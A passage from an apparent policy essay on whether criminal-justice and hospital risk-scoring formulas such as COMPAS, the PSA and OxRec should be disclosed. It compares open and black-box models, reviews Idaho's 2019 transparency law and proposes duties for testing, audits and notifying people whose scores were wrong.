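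John Arnold, whose foundation supported the development of the PSA, favored disclosure even though he thought it might drive companies away. Chaney (2019), in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, quotes him as saying that without protection from disclosure, the private sector "may not be active in risk assessments". Arnold wanted philanthropists to pay for open tools instead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the formula to the public.

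Either arrangement could pay for a formula, but agencies also need someone to program it correctly, train staff and retest it as the population changes. Vendors could sell these services for a public formula, so disclosure would probably reduce their profits but not put them out of business.

Vendors also worry that people would use published weights to cheat. Rudin replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed, because improving a credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. Few formulas meet that standard, since keeping an old credit card open to earn points, for example, does not make someone more likely to repay a loan. SCHUFA's new score should provide some evidence of how much this matters, because its predictions will get worse if people learn to collect points this way.

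Gaming is a smaller problem for reoffending scores, because nobody can change their age and officials can look up a criminal record. Answers about work or drugs are easier to fake. If the invented 30-year-old with a raw score of 0.10 falsely said he had a job, his score would fall to −0.30 and he would move from decile 7 to decile 5. Officials could prevent the lie by checking his answer, but hiding the formula wouldn't help, because he can guess without knowing the weights that a job looks better than unemployment.

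### Whether buyers can judge a score

Northpointe's claim that client agencies have full access to the scoring process is hard to verify. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the US National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), quotes researchers who wrote in 2018 that the company "refuses to share the factors, weights, scaling, and detailed validations". Those researchers were studying the PSA in Kentucky, so they may have been describing what outsiders could get, in which case their statement and Northpointe's could both be true.

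Access also helps only if the buyer has someone able to use it. The Dutch probation service had OxRec's code and its published formula for seven years and did not notice that they differed. Many American counties choose tools on their own. According to KTVB's *Predicting risk*, Chaney, an Idaho legislator, found little information when he looked into the tools used in his state.

Buyers may also lack a strong reason to look for errors. Rudin points out that a prisoner can serve extra years because of a mistyped answer, while the company that designed the complicated score is unaffected. The agency that bought it usually loses little either. A score that is too high harms the person scored, and one that is too low can harm a future victim. Neither chose the software, so competition between vendors is unlikely to remove errors by itself.

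### Replacing secret scores with open ones

Rudin argues that secrecy buys no accuracy in predicting reoffending. Her example is a rule that a computer program derived from the Broward County data. It predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups and for nobody else:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses
- people of any age with more than three earlier offenses.

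According to Rudin, the rule's rates of correct and incorrect predictions in Broward are similar to those of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, likewise found that a simple two-input formula was nearly equivalent to COMPAS.

Criminologists have disagreed about whether complicated methods predict recidivism better. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) cites one team that found substantial gains from machine learning and another that found no real advantage over older statistical methods. The paper's own tests support the second team's finding.

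The most thorough comparison is by Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*. They used 1,956 records from Broward and about 250,000 from Kentucky to predict six kinds of crime, each over six months and two years. They counted only new charges that led to a conviction. One of their open models for Kentucky uses nothing but the number of earlier arrests. It gives one point for having at least two, another for at least three and a third for at least five, then converts the points into a probability:

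chance of a new conviction within two years = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 − points))

| Earlier arrests | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicted chance | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

On every task, the best open model's AUC was within 0.026 of the best black-box model's. The best open models also outperformed COMPAS in Broward and the PSA in both places.

The most accurate open models, however, were not the shortest. One of the best for Kentucky adds up scores from 28 thresholds on 14 facts about a person, which anyone can inspect but few judges could memorize. Short point tables like the one above did somewhat worse in Kentucky, and the PSA narrowly beat them at predicting general reoffending over two years. The evidence that open models lose almost no accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that very short ones lose almost none.

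equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had probably built and tested their formula on the same data, which makes a formula look better than it is. This effect should be small for a formula with only two inputs. But equivant was right to ask for a test elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues took models built on Broward data to Kentucky, the open ones lost between 0.046 and 0.120 in AUC on general reoffending over two years. Models trained in Broward had a home advantage there over COMPAS, which Northpointe had developed on other populations. Some of their lead may come from local data. An agency can get that benefit without secrecy, though, by fitting an open model to its own records.

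equivant also said that equal accuracy confirmed that COMPAS works. It does support the claim that COMPAS predicts about as well as other tools. It also gives a buyer less reason to accept a secret formula when a free public one predicts equally well.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova raised a different objection in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the work of Rudin and colleagues. In a passage they quote, she warns that a simple model may hide the bias of unrepresentative data just as well as a black box does. A table that counts arrests doesn't show whether the police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct. Rudin and colleagues answer that many models predict about equally well, so developers can often find one that is both simple and fair. Even if they can, someone still has to measure fairness separately.

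Open rules are at least easier to argue about. Many people would object to a rule that predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man. Rudin and colleagues value the rule because readers can see what is wrong with it, though they don't recommend using it.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate open model exists. This would cause disputes over what counts as equally accurate, and Rudin concedes that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. As a weaker alternative, she proposes making vendors report how well open methods perform on the same task, which would give buyers a figure they rarely have.

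The case for publishing the formula is strong for reoffending scores, because secrecy seems to add no accuracy and does little to prevent gaming. The case is weaker for hospital software. Epic's second sepsis model predicted better than its simpler first version, though perhaps not only because it was more complex. Publishing the thousands of branches in its decision trees would not help a nurse, and independent tests of the model's accuracy matter more than disclosure.

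### Testing a score without publishing it

OxRec is the best argument for prioritizing testing over disclosure, because critics studied its public formula while the errors were in the program. The Partnership on AI asks for both testing and disclosure, with independent review of the tools and their data followed by continuing audits.

Testers still need a specification to compare the program with. A confidential specification would be enough for an official tester, but not for the person being scored.

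Glenn Rodríguez's case shows why the person being assessed may need the formula too. According to Rudin and colleagues, a parole board turned Rodríguez down after someone had entered wrong information in his COMPAS assessment. He found the mistake only afterwards and could not get the decision changed, because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. With the formula's weights, he could have recalculated the score.

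A public formula doesn't prevent such mistakes. Rudin and colleagues also describe a California case in which someone entered too short a criminal record for a defendant into a simple, open scoring system. The court released the man, and he killed a bystander before his trial.

### The argument for abolition

In 2018, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, speaking for about 100 American civil rights groups, said that jurisdictions "should not use risk assessment instruments in pretrial decision making". The following year, 27 university researchers warned that the tools rely on "deeply flawed data", because the police are more likely to arrest Black and Latino people than white people for the same conduct. A correct manual would not solve this problem, and could make it worse by making an unjust score look officially approved.

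The law professor Eaglin argues that developers of sentencing tools make value judgments about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment, and that no law guides these choices. Documentation can reveal the choices, but it can't give a private company the authority to make them.

Rudin and colleagues reply that judges who don't use scores are also black boxes, and are more biased and inconsistent than the scores. The Partnership on AI considers this comparison too narrow and says legislators should also ask whether other reforms could achieve the same goals at lower cost or with less risk to civil rights. Scores also may not bring the expected benefits. Chaney cites a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that the PSA barely reduced Kentucky's jail population, while missed court dates and pretrial crime rose slightly.

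People who want to abolish risk-assessment tools can still support disclosure while courts use them. The Leadership Conference said that any tools courts do use should be transparent, independently validated and open to challenge by defense lawyers. Disclosure could also help the case for abolition, as a debate in Idaho showed.

### What happened in Idaho

Chaney's original bill, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019), would have required the state and its counties to validate a tool as "free of bias" and publish the report before using it. Chaney writes that the tools' users effectively admitted they could not meet this test, so the bill would have ended use of the tools. Legislators removed the requirement and kept the part on transparency.

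Chaney expected vendors to fight the ban on trade-secret claims, but they did not. The final House vote was 60 to 0, and the governor signed the bill in March 2019. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) calls it the first state law of its kind.

The lack of resistance may mean that nobody lost much under the law. KTVB reported later that year that Ada County, which includes Boise, used a tool with eight questions worth up to 14 points in total. Neighboring Canyon County had used a similar tool from Virginia since 2009, and neither county's tool relied on a secret commercial formula.

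Courts and counties continued to use risk scores under the law. Bannock County compared several tools, chose the PSA and planned to collect 18 months of data to validate it locally. In November 2024, the Idaho Supreme Court limited judges to tools it had approved, starting in January 2025 (*In Re*, 2024). It approved the PSA and the Virginia tool, on condition that they pass local validation within five years and every five years after that.

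Idaho therefore shows that a state can ban secrecy and still have pretrial scores. It is weaker evidence about what a ban would do where courts already rely on a secret product. There also seems to be no published case of a defendant or researcher using the law to find a faulty score. The law opens the records to inspection, but its text in FindLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools* doesn't require anyone to inspect them or to notify people whose scores were wrong.

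### Five duties and what they would catch

A legislature, court system or large buyer could impose more specific duties than Idaho did. The costs below are rough judgments, since nobody seems to have published a full estimate.

| Duty | Who would act | Main cost | Gap it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a technical specification for each version | Vendor | Staff time at each release, and some secrecy | Formula and table gaps |
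| Publish test cases with expected results | Vendor, with an outside check | Small for simple scores, but may reveal the weights | Formula gaps, implementation errors |
| Test every installation and update | Buyer or an independent laboratory | Days of work for a simple score, more for a complex one | Implementation errors, wrong tables or settings |
| Accept audits and give up secrecy claims | Buyer and vendor, by contract | Higher prices or fewer bidders | None directly, but makes other checks possible |
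| Correct errors and notify people | Vendor and buyer | Potentially large, if many cases need review | None directly, but limits the harm from all of them |

A versioned specification would define every input, including whether the score counts arrests or charges. It would also give the weights, any transformation of age, the treatment of missing answers, and the cut-points for each norm group. The practitioner guide could stay simple and cite the specification by version number, which would answer Northpointe's objection that a guide for officers is the wrong place for technical detail. A vendor allowed to keep its weights secret could still publish the rest.

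Version numbers matter even for open tools. In November 2019, Ada County switched to a revised questionnaire that asked whether people had a job at the time of arrest, rather than over the past two years. Canyon County had changed how the Virginia tool handles missed court dates. A correct description of one county's score could be wrong for the other county's score, or for the same county's score a year earlier.

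**Public test cases** are invented people paired with the results the software should give them. For the invented score, one case would be a 30-year-old with three arrests, one return to custody, no job and a diploma, who should get a raw score of 0.10, a decile of 7 and the label "medium". A good set would also include cases just above and just below each cut-point.

Someone has to work out the expected results of the test cases from the specification, without using the program. If the vendor copies them from its own software, a faulty program will pass. Vendors with secret weights would resist publishing the cases, because when a score is a simple weighted sum, anyone with enough cases can solve for the weights. These vendors could instead give the cases in confidence to the agencies that buy the software, but then people outside those agencies could not run the test.

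For acceptance testing, the buyer would run the cases on its own system before using a score and again after every update. It should also follow several real people's records from the court database to the final report, because invented cases typed in by hand would not reveal a faulty data feed. New York's laboratory could have found the effect of its undisclosed change to FST by rerunning its validation samples.

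These tests can't find an accuracy gap, because that requires data on later outcomes. Some places ask outsiders to validate their tools. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (Access to Justice Lab, 2025) describes one such study, which Harvard researchers did for the Illinois county. Idaho's five-year interval is reasonable for this kind of study but far too long for checking the program itself, because a fault in an update could affect thousands of people before the next validation.

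A buyer has the most power before signing the contract. It can require the vendor to provide the specification, allow tests and publication of the results, and give notice of every change. It can also bar the vendor from citing trade secrecy to withhold a calculation from the person scored. The city of Amsterdam's standard terms for buying algorithms include audit rights, but there seems to be no published study of whether these terms have exposed a faulty score.

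A small county can't dictate terms to a company like Epic, but a state court system has more bargaining power. Idaho's list of approved tools has much the same effect as a purchasing rule. NAPSA recommends that agencies choose transparent, locally validated tools from non-profit developers, which would avoid much of the negotiation.

Contracts should also leave employees free to report faults. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Katyal argues for whistleblower protection because outsiders often can't see inside proprietary systems. A programmer may know about an undisclosed step that ordinary tests would take years to reveal.

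Idaho lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, but they have to suspect a problem first. A duty to notify would require those who know about a fault to tell the people it affects. The agency would store each person's answers, the software version and the result. After finding a fault, it would recalculate the scores and write to everyone whose category had changed, as well as their lawyers and the court, starting with people still in custody.

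For OxRec, this could mean recalculating about 300,000 assessments, if the service used the tool as often throughout those seven years as it did in 2023 and 2024. A computer could do that quickly if the answers are on file. Reviewing the decisions would take much more work, which is a good reason to start with changed risk categories and people still serving a sentence.

A vendor that must pay for all this might prefer not to look for faults. The buyer or an independent laboratory should therefore run the tests, and the penalty for hiding a known fault should be higher than the cost of reporting it. If the vendor caused the error, the contract could require it to pay for the recalculation and letters. An agency that programs its own score, as the Dutch service did, would have to pay for them itself.
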